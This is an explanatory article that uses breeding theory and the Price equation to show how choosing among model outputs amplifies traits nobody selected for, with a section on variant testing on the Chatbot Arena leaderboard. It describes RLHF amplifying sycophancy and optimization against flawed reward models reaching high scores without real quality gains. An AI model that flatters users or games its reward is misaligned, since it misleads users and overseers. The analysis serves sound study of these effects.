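# Human selection among model outputs and the unwanted traits it amplifies

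## Choosing among model outputs as a form of breeding

Human selection among model outputs means having a generative AI model produce several answers to one request and keeping the one a person likes best. Chatbot users do this when they regenerate a reply, and developers do it on a large scale when they pay people to mark the better of two answers and train on the results. The choice resembles a stockbreeder's decision about which animals to breed. Geneticists worked out long ago how such decisions change a herd, including traits the breeder was not selecting for, and much of that theory also applies to AI models.

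A magazine editor who needs a short article in favour of a new tram line might send the same request to a language model 16 times, read the drafts and keep the most convincing one. The drafts would also differ in length, number of errors and how much they flatter the reader's opinions. A *trait* is any measurable property of this kind. *Curation* is any choice by a person, like the editor's, of which sampled outputs to keep, publish, reward or train on.

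### Where the drafts come from and where the choices go

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) describes a language model as a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a character, a word or a piece of a word. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the message is complete. The same request therefore yields different drafts. Early differences tend to grow, because a draft that opens with a statistic is likely to continue differently from one that opens with an anecdote. A model and a request together define a population of possible drafts, of which the editor has seen 16.

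The editor's procedure, which engineers call *best-of-n*, is to generate n outputs for one prompt and keep the one that a person or a scoring program ranks highest.

A recorded choice is called a *preference label*. Xu and colleagues write it as a pair consisting of the set of alternatives and the one the person picked. The set usually has two members. Companies collect these labels from hired annotators and ordinary users, as when ChatGPT shows two replies side by side. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to beat the others shown, and every answer in the set may be wrong.

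People cannot read everything a model produces, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs as the labellers would. In the most common version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a labeller prefers one output to the other: equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually holds the adjustment back. It grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the adjusted model has moved from the *base model*. (Many writers reserve "base model" for a model fresh from its first training on raw text. Here it means whichever model people sampled from before the selection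 in question.)

A simpler method is to fine-tune an existing model on the chosen outputs, which means training it further to imitate them. Lambert describes this method under the name rejection sampling. Developers pick a set of prompts, sample several answers to each, rank the answers with a reward model and train the starting model on the top ones.

Developers can define the "top" answers in more than one way. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five best answers overall gives two examples for one prompt and none for another, whose answers all scored modestly. The second rule therefore selects among prompts as well as answers, so a developer who adopts it for convenience may unintentionally change the mix of subjects in the training data.

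### The breeder's equation

Suppose that the sheep on a farm yield an average of 4 kg of wool a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8 kg. The *variance*, the usual measure of spread in genetics, is the square of the standard deviation. The farmer breeds only from the highest-yielding quarter of the rams and the highest-yielding quarter of the ewes. If yields follow a bell curve, these animals average about 5 kg. Breeders call the difference between the mean of the chosen animals and the mean of all the candidates, here about 1 kg, the *selection differential*, S.

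The lambs grow up and yield 4.3 kg on average. The change in the mean from one generation to the next, 0.3 kg, is the *response*, R. The lambs have kept three tenths of their parents' advantage, and that fraction is the *heritability* of wool yield in this flock, written h². Hence the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The rest of the advantage disappears because a heavy fleece is an imperfect guide to what a sheep will pass on. Some of the chosen sheep had better pasture, and others had lucky combinations of genes, which break up when each parent contributes half. Parents reliably transmit only the part of their genetic value that adds up gene by gene. Heritability is the share of a trait's total variance that comes from differences in this additive part. In *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of their treatise on quantitative genetics, Walsh and Lynch trace elements of the equation to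 Karl Pearson in 1903 and its popularity to the American breeder Jay Lush in 1937.

They also give the conditions under which it works. A graph of offspring against the average of their two parents has to be a straight line, with h² as its slope. If the line bends, two groups of parents with the same mean can have offspring with different means, so S alone no longer predicts the result. The flock's mean must also stay constant without selection. Selection of both parents matters too. If the farmer had chosen the ewes carefully but taken rams at random, the response would have been half as large, 0.15 kg.

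S depends on how variable the flock is, so a lax farmer with very uneven sheep can record a larger S than a strict farmer with uniform ones. Breeders therefore divide S by the trait's standard deviation to get the *selection intensity*, i. Walsh and Lynch give an i of 1.27 for keeping the top quarter of a normally distributed population and 2.06 for keeping the top twentieth, whatever the trait or its units.

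The editor's case fits the first half of this scheme. The 16 drafts are the candidates, persuasiveness is the selected trait, and S is the difference in persuasiveness between the kept draft and the average one (for the best of 16, about 1.8 standard deviations if persuasiveness follows a bell curve). There is no response yet, because there is no next generation. Similarly, a farmer who picks the heaviest lamb to eat does not change next year's flock. Lambert writes that best-of-n "does not modify the underlying model", so a seventeenth draft would come from the same population as the first 16.

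Two things complicate this division. The magazine's readers never see the rejected drafts, so for them the traits of the published text have already shifted by the whole of S. And a choice made for immediate use can later be used to train a model. Lambert notes that image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and that the companies then train on the record of which picture the user took. Whether chatbot users' choices feed into training or only into comparisons between models depends on the application, though the user clicks in the same way in either case. Once a developer trains on the choices, there is a response to measure, but a trained model has no genes, and it takes evidence to show how far anything in it behaves like heritability.

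### Choosing is optimization

Optimizing means searching a range of possibilities for those that score high on some criterion. The editor did this without a formula or any intention of improving a machine, but such selection is mathematically close to training. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves that the outputs of best-of-n have essentially the same distribution as those of a model trained by RLHF, provided the reward is first rescaled in a particular way that preserves the ranking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both procedures as ways of reweighting the base model's outputs, so that high-ranking outputs become more common and low-ranking ones rarer. Increasing n in selection, like weakening the KL penalty in training, shifts the outputs further towards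 the top of the ranking.

Reweighting acts on whole outputs, so an editor who chooses a draft for its persuasiveness also keeps its other traits. If the more convincing drafts also tend to give shaky figures without qualification, the chosen draft will, on average, contain more of these figures than a typical draft, even if the editor never noticed them or would have objected to them. More generally, Shapira and colleagues state that a trait becomes more frequent under optimization if it is more frequent among high-reward outputs than among the base model's outputs overall, and that stronger optimization of the right kind increases its frequency further.

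Traits unrelated to persuasiveness change only by chance, and traits that tend to go with dull drafts become less common. Some changes may be welcome. If this editor happens to find accurate drafts more convincing, accuracy increases even though the editor didn't select for it directly. But the editor cannot tell which of these changes occurred just from having picked the most convincing draft.

Selection can act only on qualities that vary, so a choice can fail to reinforce the quality that the chooser believes it rewards. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, gives the example of two correct replies to a mathematics question. The labeller's preference between them cannot reinforce correctness. It reinforces whatever led the labeller to prefer one reply, perhaps its brevity or authoritative voice. Similarly, choosing among 16 equally well-researched drafts would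 not reinforce good research.

Charles Darwin saw the general pattern in farm animals long before anyone could describe it mathematically. The first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* collects cases in which one feature accompanies another for no evident reason. Pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and pigeons with long beaks have large ones, so a fancier who breeds for the beak also changes the feet. Darwin concluded that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity is almost bound to change other parts of the animal without intending to. He attributed this to "mysterious" laws of correlation, since he had no working theory of inheritance. Geneticists now call a change in one trait that results from selection on another a *correlated response*, and they can often predict its size.

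### Unconscious selection and uncontrolled selection

Darwin's second observation that bears on the editor is that people can change a breed without trying to. In the chapter *Selection by Man* in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), he distinguishes methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a predetermined standard, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value most and destroy the others. The *Origin* gives the example of a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed", but over generations he and others like him do alter it. Darwin thought the two kinds of selection blended into one another and were distinct only in extreme cases.

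Darwin wrote that slow changes of this kind go unrecognised unless somebody measured or carefully drew the breed long before. The agricultural writer William Youatt described a good example. Two sheep farmers, Buckley and Burgess, had each kept a flock of Leicesters for more than fifty years, both bred purely from Robert Bakewell's stock. Neither farmer wanted a new strain, yet the flocks came to look like different varieties. Darwin attributed this to unconscious selection. Small closed flocks also drift apart by chance, so the case proves less about selection than Darwin supposed, but it is still good evidence that a breed can change a great deal under owners who intend no change.

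Most curation of AI outputs is similarly *uncontrolled*. Selection is uncontrolled to the extent that nobody has written down the criterion, recorded how strong the selection was, or measured the traits outside the criterion. The editor's choice was uncontrolled in all three ways. The editor judged which draft was "most convincing" by how it felt to read, the 15 rejected drafts are gone, and no one compared their length or errors with those of the published draft.

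Professional labelling does better, though unevenly. Companies that buy preference labels give annotators a written criterion in long instructions, and they know how many answers they sampled. Outsiders seldom know this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The most important gap is the traits the criterion leaves out. Lambert's example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their stated beliefs at the expense of truth. It reflects something in the labellers, and the people who write their instructions often don't think to mention it. Wordiness enters in a similar way but is easier to detect and correct because anyone can count words.

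A laboratory can select methodically for one trait while leaving others uncontrolled. It may use a written standard and a large budget to make its models more helpful, yet not notice changes in how readily they agree with users, much as a pigeon breeder selecting for a precise beak shape might never look at the feet.

### A young subject with old parts

Several fields contribute to research on these questions. The theory of selection comes from quantitative genetics, which breeders have tested on animals and crops for about a century. The results on best-of-n and RLHF come from machine learning. Mattsson applies evolutionary game theory to RLHF, treating aligned and misaligned behaviour as competing strategies in a population. The writer Gwern draws on information theory in the essay *good ai samples*. Gwern writes that people who work with generative models act mostly "as editors or curators",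 and that one can ask how many bits of information their choices contribute.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, is the most direct link between the genetics and the machine learning. It splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection, which is a covariance between the trait and success in being selected, and a part due to imperfect transmission. Lee Altenberg applied it in 1995 to genetic algorithms, programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem. Its application to language model training is at most a few years old. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) opens with Darwin's sentence on correlation and derives the equation for the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Shapira and colleagues obtained a covariance of the same form earlier that year, starting from the mathematics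 of RLHF. The formulas are exact under their stated assumptions, but few experiments have tested them on real language models.

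## How strongly a human choice selects

The editor's best draft out of 16 was about 1.8 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft. This figure depends only on the number of drafts if persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the editor judges it without error. Real judges make mistakes, which weakens the selection, but many people also strengthen it by choosing several times in a row. People rarely record how many candidates they rejected, so the strength of much of the selection behind published AI output is unknown.

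### The best of n draws

Suppose that each draft's persuasiveness is an independent random draw from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The selection intensity of best-of-n is then the average value of the largest of n draws. With two drafts, the better one lies above the midpoint of the pair by half the gap between them. The midpoint averages 0, so the selection intensity is half the average gap. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2, so the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, and the selection intensity is about 0.56.

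For larger n, the best draft falls below some level x only if every draft does. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draft falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best draft, and averaging x over that density gives the selection intensity:

i = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The integral has a simple solution only for the smallest n, but a computer evaluates it easily.

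| Drafts (n) | Selection intensity (i) | Chance that the chosen draft beats a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% |

The last column does not depend on a normal distribution. Each of n + 1 independent drafts is equally likely to be the best, so a new draft beats the one chosen from the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1).

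The gain in selection intensity from each extra draft shrinks quickly. Going from two drafts to four adds 0.47 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. A labeller who marks the better of two replies achieves almost a third of the editor's selection intensity, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences. For a very large number of drafts n, the intensity grows roughly as √(2 ln n), but this approximation is too high at ordinary values of n, giving 2.35 for 16 drafts.

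Best-of-4 selection is weaker than a breeder's choice of the top quarter of a large flock (intensity 1.27), although both keep one candidate in four. The breeder ranks the whole flock together, while someone who takes the best of each batch of four must keep a mediocre draft when the whole batch is poor and discard a good one when a batch contains two.

### Selection measured as information

Standard deviations describe selection on one measurable trait, while the KL divergence describes how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved, whatever the chooser was looking for. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability after selection divided by its probability before. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with logarithms to base 2, and one nat is 1.44 bits. OpenAI uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization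 has taken place. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post on evolution, uses it similarly to measure how much information one round of natural selection puts into a population.

The figure for best-of-n follows from a ranking. Order everything the model might write from worst to best and give each possible draft its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of a draft at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the very best drafts become 16 times as likely and a middling draft becomes about 2,000 times rarer. The logarithm of the multiplier is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the result is:

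KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 nats, or 0.92 bits. For n = 16, it is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits.

It takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to say which of the 16 drafts won, but choosing the winner moves the distribution by less than that because the best of 16 is often not an exceptional draft. It has a 64% chance of being in the top sixteenth of everything the model could have written. The rest of the time, the editor has picked the best of a weak batch. An editor who kept sampling until a draft from the top sixteenth appeared would move the distribution by the full 4 bits. OpenAI states the general rule: if a person keeps the first sample that falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's probability. For best-of-n, the divergence is less than ln n by (n − 1)/n, which is always under one nat.

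Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value only when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. The derivation also assumes that no two different outputs tie. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the judge prefers. Best-of-4 yields the preferred output 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats against the formula's 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value rises without limit. Answers to yes-or-no questions behave like this, but the formula is accurate for articles because its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely output. If no article has a probability above one in a million, the error for 16 drafts is below 0.0005 nats. Mroueh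 (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound by another route. Beirami and colleagues note that this derivation also covers continuous outputs, such as those of image generators.

### Judges who make mistakes

An editor's score for a draft depends partly on the draft's quality and partly on accidents, such as tiredness or which draft came just before. Suppose the two are independent and each accounts for half the variance in the scores. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winning score is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.5 points above the mean. On average, half of that lead comes from quality, so the winning draft is 1.25 standard deviations better than the average draft. A perfect judge's pick would be 1.77 standard deviations better.

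The other half of the lead is luck. Each of the 16 drafts' scores is unbiased before the choice, but choosing the highest favours drafts that happened to get a generous reading, so the editor overrates the winner by 1.25 points on average.

In general, the gain in quality is the selection intensity times the square root of the share of score variance that is true quality. Breeders use the same rule. In *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, Walsh and Lynch write the response to selection as R = i·h·σ_A, where i is the selection intensity, h is the square root of heritability, and σ_A is the standard deviation of the animals' additive genetic values. An animal's fleece corresponds to the editor's score, and its genes to the draft's true quality.

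A judge this unreliable needs 100 drafts to achieve what a perfect judge achieves with 16. If three people with independent errors score the same 16 drafts and the editor averages their scores, true quality makes up three quarters of the variance in the average score, and the gain rises to 1.53. The editor could get slightly more, about 1.58, by having one judge read 48 drafts once. Both plans use the same number of readings, so the choice depends mainly on what drafts cost. Neither plan removes an error that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers.

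A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it doesn't average out its errors. Best-of-16 selection still moves the output distribution by the full 1.84 nats, but part of that movement is towards outputs whose faults the reward model misses.

These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* considers heavy-tailed errors, where huge misjudgements are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. It shows that a trained model can then reach arbitrarily high scores while its outputs are on average no better than the base model's. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization improves quality. The theorem covers training with a KL penalty, but best-of-n has a similar problem when n is very large, because the top-scoring output is increasingly likely to be one that the judge has badly misjudged.

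### Small choices add up

Writers who work with a language model often choose among its continuations every few sentences. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe an interface they built for this around GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The interface generates several continuations of a story and keeps them all. The writer can extend any of them, so the story grows as a branching tree.

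Suppose a writer reads four continuations, picks one, reads four continuations of that one, and repeats this until they have made ten picks. The finished story is one of 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths. Specifying that path takes two bits per pick, so the ten picks can contribute at most 20 bits. If the writer always picks the best of the four, the KL formula gives a tighter limit of 0.92 bits per pick, or 9.2 bits in total.

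A writer who picks the best of four candidates for each of a story's ten passages reads only 40 passages. If the story's quality is the sum of ten independent passage qualities, all equally variable, each pick raises the total by 1.03 standard deviations of a single passage, and ten picks raise it by 10.3. The standard deviation of whole unselected stories is only √10, or 3.2, in the same units, because good and bad passages partly cancel. The chosen story is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations above the average one. A writer choosing among complete stories would have to read 1,000 to do as well.

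Real passages depend on one another, and an exciting turn may lead to a dull chapter, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Still, Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block with an n ten times smaller generally matches ordinary best-of-n.

*Selection As Noisy Channel* recounts a parallel from evolution, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 finding that the total selection needed to spread a gene variant through a whole population depends only on how rare the variant was at the start. Weak selection over many generations adds up to the same total as strong selection over a few. A variant that begins at one in a million requires 20 bits of selection in either case, the same as the writer's path.

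Reynolds and McDonell had five test users, who produced the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. The stories had "surprisingly long-range coherence", although GPT-3 could take in only a limited stretch of text at a time, and they found that users could easily keep a narrative consistent by choosing among the outputs. This is the impression of two enthusiastic designers who made no comparison with unselected text, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic. They also noticed that when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's words. Even users who write nothing may still determine where the story goes through the outputs they choose.

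A person's choices matter only where the model has several different continuations that are likely. Ten choices between near-identical continuations would barely change the story. Reynolds and McDonell observed that GPT-3 often gave one token a probability above 99%, and that forcing a branch at such a point produced incoherent text. They proposed branching where the probability is spread over several tokens.

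### Choices that nobody records

A chatbot user may regenerate an answer until one looks acceptable. If the top quarter of answers is acceptable, this takes four attempts on average, and the kept answers have a selection intensity of 1.27. This is stronger selection than picking the best of four answers, which uses the same average number of answers. The chatbot company may log the clicks, but a colleague who receives the answer by email cannot tell how many attempts it took.

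Pictures and texts that people share online have usually been through a similar process. Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, recommends "brute-force search" and "rigorous curation" as ways of making generated work worth a reader's attention. Masley, in *AI art as curation*, compares making an AI image to finding a neat rock. The finder didn't shape the rock, but may deserve some credit for knowing where to look. Rounds of this kind multiply. If each user posts the best of four pictures and a website promotes the best of 100 posts, visitors see the best of 400, nearly three standard deviations above the average picture, provided that users and website have the same taste. Nothing in the picture reveals this. (Some developers also train on the pictures that users pick, so the effect can outlast the post.)

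Demonstrations of what a model can do raise the same difficulty. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A developer who films the success shows that the model can do the task, but viewers learn little about how often it does. Similarly, the stories from Reynolds and McDonell's test users are good evidence of what GPT-3 and a patient reader could do together, but not of what GPT-3 would have written alone.

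None of these cases reports n, the number of outputs the person chose from. If the editor printed "best of 16" under the article, a reader who assumed that the drafts' persuasiveness was normally distributed, and trusted the editor to pick the most persuasive one, could estimate that a typical draft was 1.77 standard deviations less persuasive than the published one.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

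Developers also choose among whole models. Near the end of development, they often pick one to release from several variants that differ in their final training. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The site converts these votes into scores with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91% of votes between them, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

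Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied how developers used Chatbot Arena, drawing on records of about 2 million votes that covered 243 models from 42 providers. The public records omit private tests, so from January to March 2025 they also sampled 5,864 contests with a script that prompted the anonymous models for the name of their developer. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are only a rough guide to normal practice, because they rely on the models' own answers and the sampling coincided with the Llama 4 release.

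If the scores of 27 variants follow a bell curve, the best will be about two standard deviations above their average. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the provider with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made clear that its experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators were adding the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

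Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. The published margins of error were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, so chance easily explains a 17-point gap. A developer who published only the higher score would still benefit. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the variants.

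Arena, which runs the leaderboard, published a point-by-point reply. It argued that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added 100 points, because that figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. A technical note on Arena's side, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation had confused chance variation in the votes with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

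The later version of the study gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives 100 points for ten. An appendix now separates luck from real differences. With 3,000 votes, scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln n) to calculate that the best score will be 17.7 points too high. The exact selection intensity for 50 draws is 2.25, which lowers the figure to 14. That is close to Arena's 11, so Arena and Singh and colleagues hardly disagree about luck.

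They disagree about variants that really differ in quality. If the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is about 56 points by the appendix's calculation. The exact intensity gives about 47, and by the rule for noisy judges about 43 of those are real and 4 are luck. New votes would therefore remove only a small part of the winner's lead. This fits Arena's argument that any sizeable boost must come from a better model. But a company with 50 attempts still has an advantage over a company with one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families ranks higher because its developer can test several variants while the rival submits only one. The released model's score reflects its quality, but the ranking no longer shows which developer generally makes better models.

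"Better" here also means better at winning votes from the Arena's visitors. To test how specialised that skill is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that another AI model judges ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. The experiment also tested training on the site's data rather than choosing among finished variants, though private testing supplies such data too. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of the site's requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

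Most of the study's authors work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the project began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few contests. Arena also has an interest in defending its ranking. The statistical argument doesn't depend on either party's good faith, because Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is expected to exceed their average whenever the scores vary.

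*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena forbid developers from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena chose a milder remedy. Its policy of April 30, 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants anonymously, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. A model tested this way carries a "preliminary" score after its release until enough new votes have arrived to correct for luck in the private test. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested or how the rejected ones scored.

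## Why traits that nobody chose also change

When the editor chooses the most convincing draft, other traits, such as length or the number of mistakes, can also shift. How much a trait shifts depends on its covariance with the choice. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A correlation is the covariance with both quantities measured in standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

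### Selection as a change of weights

Suppose a model can write only four different articles in response to a request, all equally likely, and the editor draws two and keeps the more convincing one.

| Draft | Unsupported claims | Chance before selection | Chance after selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (least convincing) | 0 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 1.25 |
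| D (most convincing) | 3 | 4/16 | 7/16 | 1.75 |

Draft A wins only if the editor draws it twice, while draft D wins whenever the editor draws it. A draft's weight is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. The drafts average 1.5 unsupported claims before selection. The average among chosen drafts is the mean of each draft's claims multiplied by its weight, or (0 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 5.25)/4 = 2. Selection therefore adds an average of half a claim per article, even though the editor did not count unsupported claims.

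The weights average exactly 1, because the chances add up to 1 both before and after selection. Subtracting the old mean of the trait is therefore the same as subtracting the average weight times the average trait, and the shift is a covariance:

S = Cov(w, z)

Here w is the weight and z is the trait. The same four weights give the shift in word count, spelling mistakes or any other measurable trait of the drafts. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls this formula the Robertson–Price identity, after the geneticist Alan Robertson, who noted it in 1966, and George Price. In breeding, w is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average number.

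The identity holds even when the relation between two things is curved, although a covariance usually measures how well a straight line describes that relation. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that this is because the weights already record how much more common each draft became, whatever the shape of the relation behind them.

### The Price equation

The identity assumes that the magazine prints each chosen draft as the model wrote it. Suppose instead that a copy editor deletes one unsupported claim from any chosen draft that has two or more. The traits of the drafts now change as well as their frequencies. Let q be a draft's chance before selection and q′ its chance afterwards, and let z and z′ be its number of claims before and after copy-editing. The total change in the mean is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits this into two sums:

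Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

Since q′ = wq, the Price equation follows:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The covariance is the selection term, the change that comes from some drafts becoming more common while every draft stays as it was. The transmission term is the average change within drafts, weighted by their new frequencies (E means the average over the original population). In the example, the copy editor removes one claim from each of drafts B and D, which make up 10/16 of what the editor chooses, so the transmission term is −0.625. The selection term is still +0.5. Printed articles therefore average 1.375 unsupported claims, slightly fewer than the model's raw drafts, even though the editor's choice raised the average.

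In the farmer's flock, the selection term was the chosen parents' advantage of 1 kg of wool. Their lambs inherited only 0.3 kg of it, so the transmission term was −0.7 kg.

Price (1970) presented the result in *Selection and Covariance* as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general". In one non-genetic example, if students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start the course and those who complete it. If taking the course also changes students' IQ, the transmission term has to be added.

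For a language model in training, the population is everything the model might write, and w is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Soubki and colleagues point out that the transmission term is zero for any trait that one can read off the text, such as flattery, because the same reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for internal traits, such as how strongly a concept registers in the network's activity, because training may change how the network represents the concept. Their derivation also assumes that any output with zero probability before the step still has zero probability after it.

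These weights record what a training step did, which may differ from what the reward called for. A long-running complaint about the Price equation rests on this point. As Frank recounts, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation the equivalent of a tautology and warned that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank had used the phrase "mathematical tautology" before them, but not as a criticism. Much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in two ways, which is useful when the second makes clear something that was hard to see in the first.

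The critics are right that the equation, being a tautology, cannot by itself predict whether unsupported claims will increase. Somebody first has to supply the weights. This is hard for wild animals, because nobody knows in advance which ones will leave more offspring. But best-of-n and RLHF are precisely defined procedures, so one can work out their weights beforehand and use the equation to make a forecast.

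### The weights for best-of-n and RLHF

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a draft at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, as the calculation of its KL divergence showed. Putting this weight into the covariance gives a theorem of Shapira and colleagues. If g is a trait and U is the percentile of an output's score among everything the model might write, selection shifts the mean of g by:

n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

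The theorem holds for any trait with a bounded range and does not require a normal distribution. It assumes independent draws and a single winner each time, and it is badly wrong when ties are common. For the model described earlier with two equally likely outputs, it would put the preferred output's share after best-of-4 at an impossible 137.5%, instead of 15/16. For short answers, it is safer to calculate the weights directly, as in the table of four drafts.

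For RLHF, let r be an output's reward and β the strength of optimization, which is large when the KL penalty is weak. The ideal result of training multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr) and then divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the base model's outputs, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The shift in the trait is therefore:

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The formula is exact only if training reaches the ideal result. Real runs stop early, adjust a network of limited size, and use a reward model trained on a finite number of labels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations can change the predicted effect. Experiments on real models are therefore needed to show how accurate the formula is in practice.

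When β is small, the shift is approximately β·Cov(g, r). For a trait that an output either has or lacks, this gives a simple rule: weak optimization makes the trait more common if outputs with the trait have a higher average reward than outputs without it. (The same analysis yields a penalty on the reward that would cancel the shift.)

Best-of-n uses only how the scores rank, and it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. RLHF uses the size of the reward, so a very large reward can make a rare output hundreds of times more likely.

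### The example of 16 drafts

Suppose that 10% of the model's drafts contain an unsupported claim. Assume that the tendency to overstate varies between drafts along a bell curve, and that a draft contains an unsupported claim whenever its tendency is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Suppose also that this tendency has a correlation of 0.3 with convincingness.

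When both traits are measured in standard deviations, a draft's tendency to overstate equals 0.3 times its convincingness plus a remainder unrelated to convincingness. On average, choosing the most convincing of 16 drafts raises convincingness by 1.77 and does not change the remainder, so the tendency to overstate rises by 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations.

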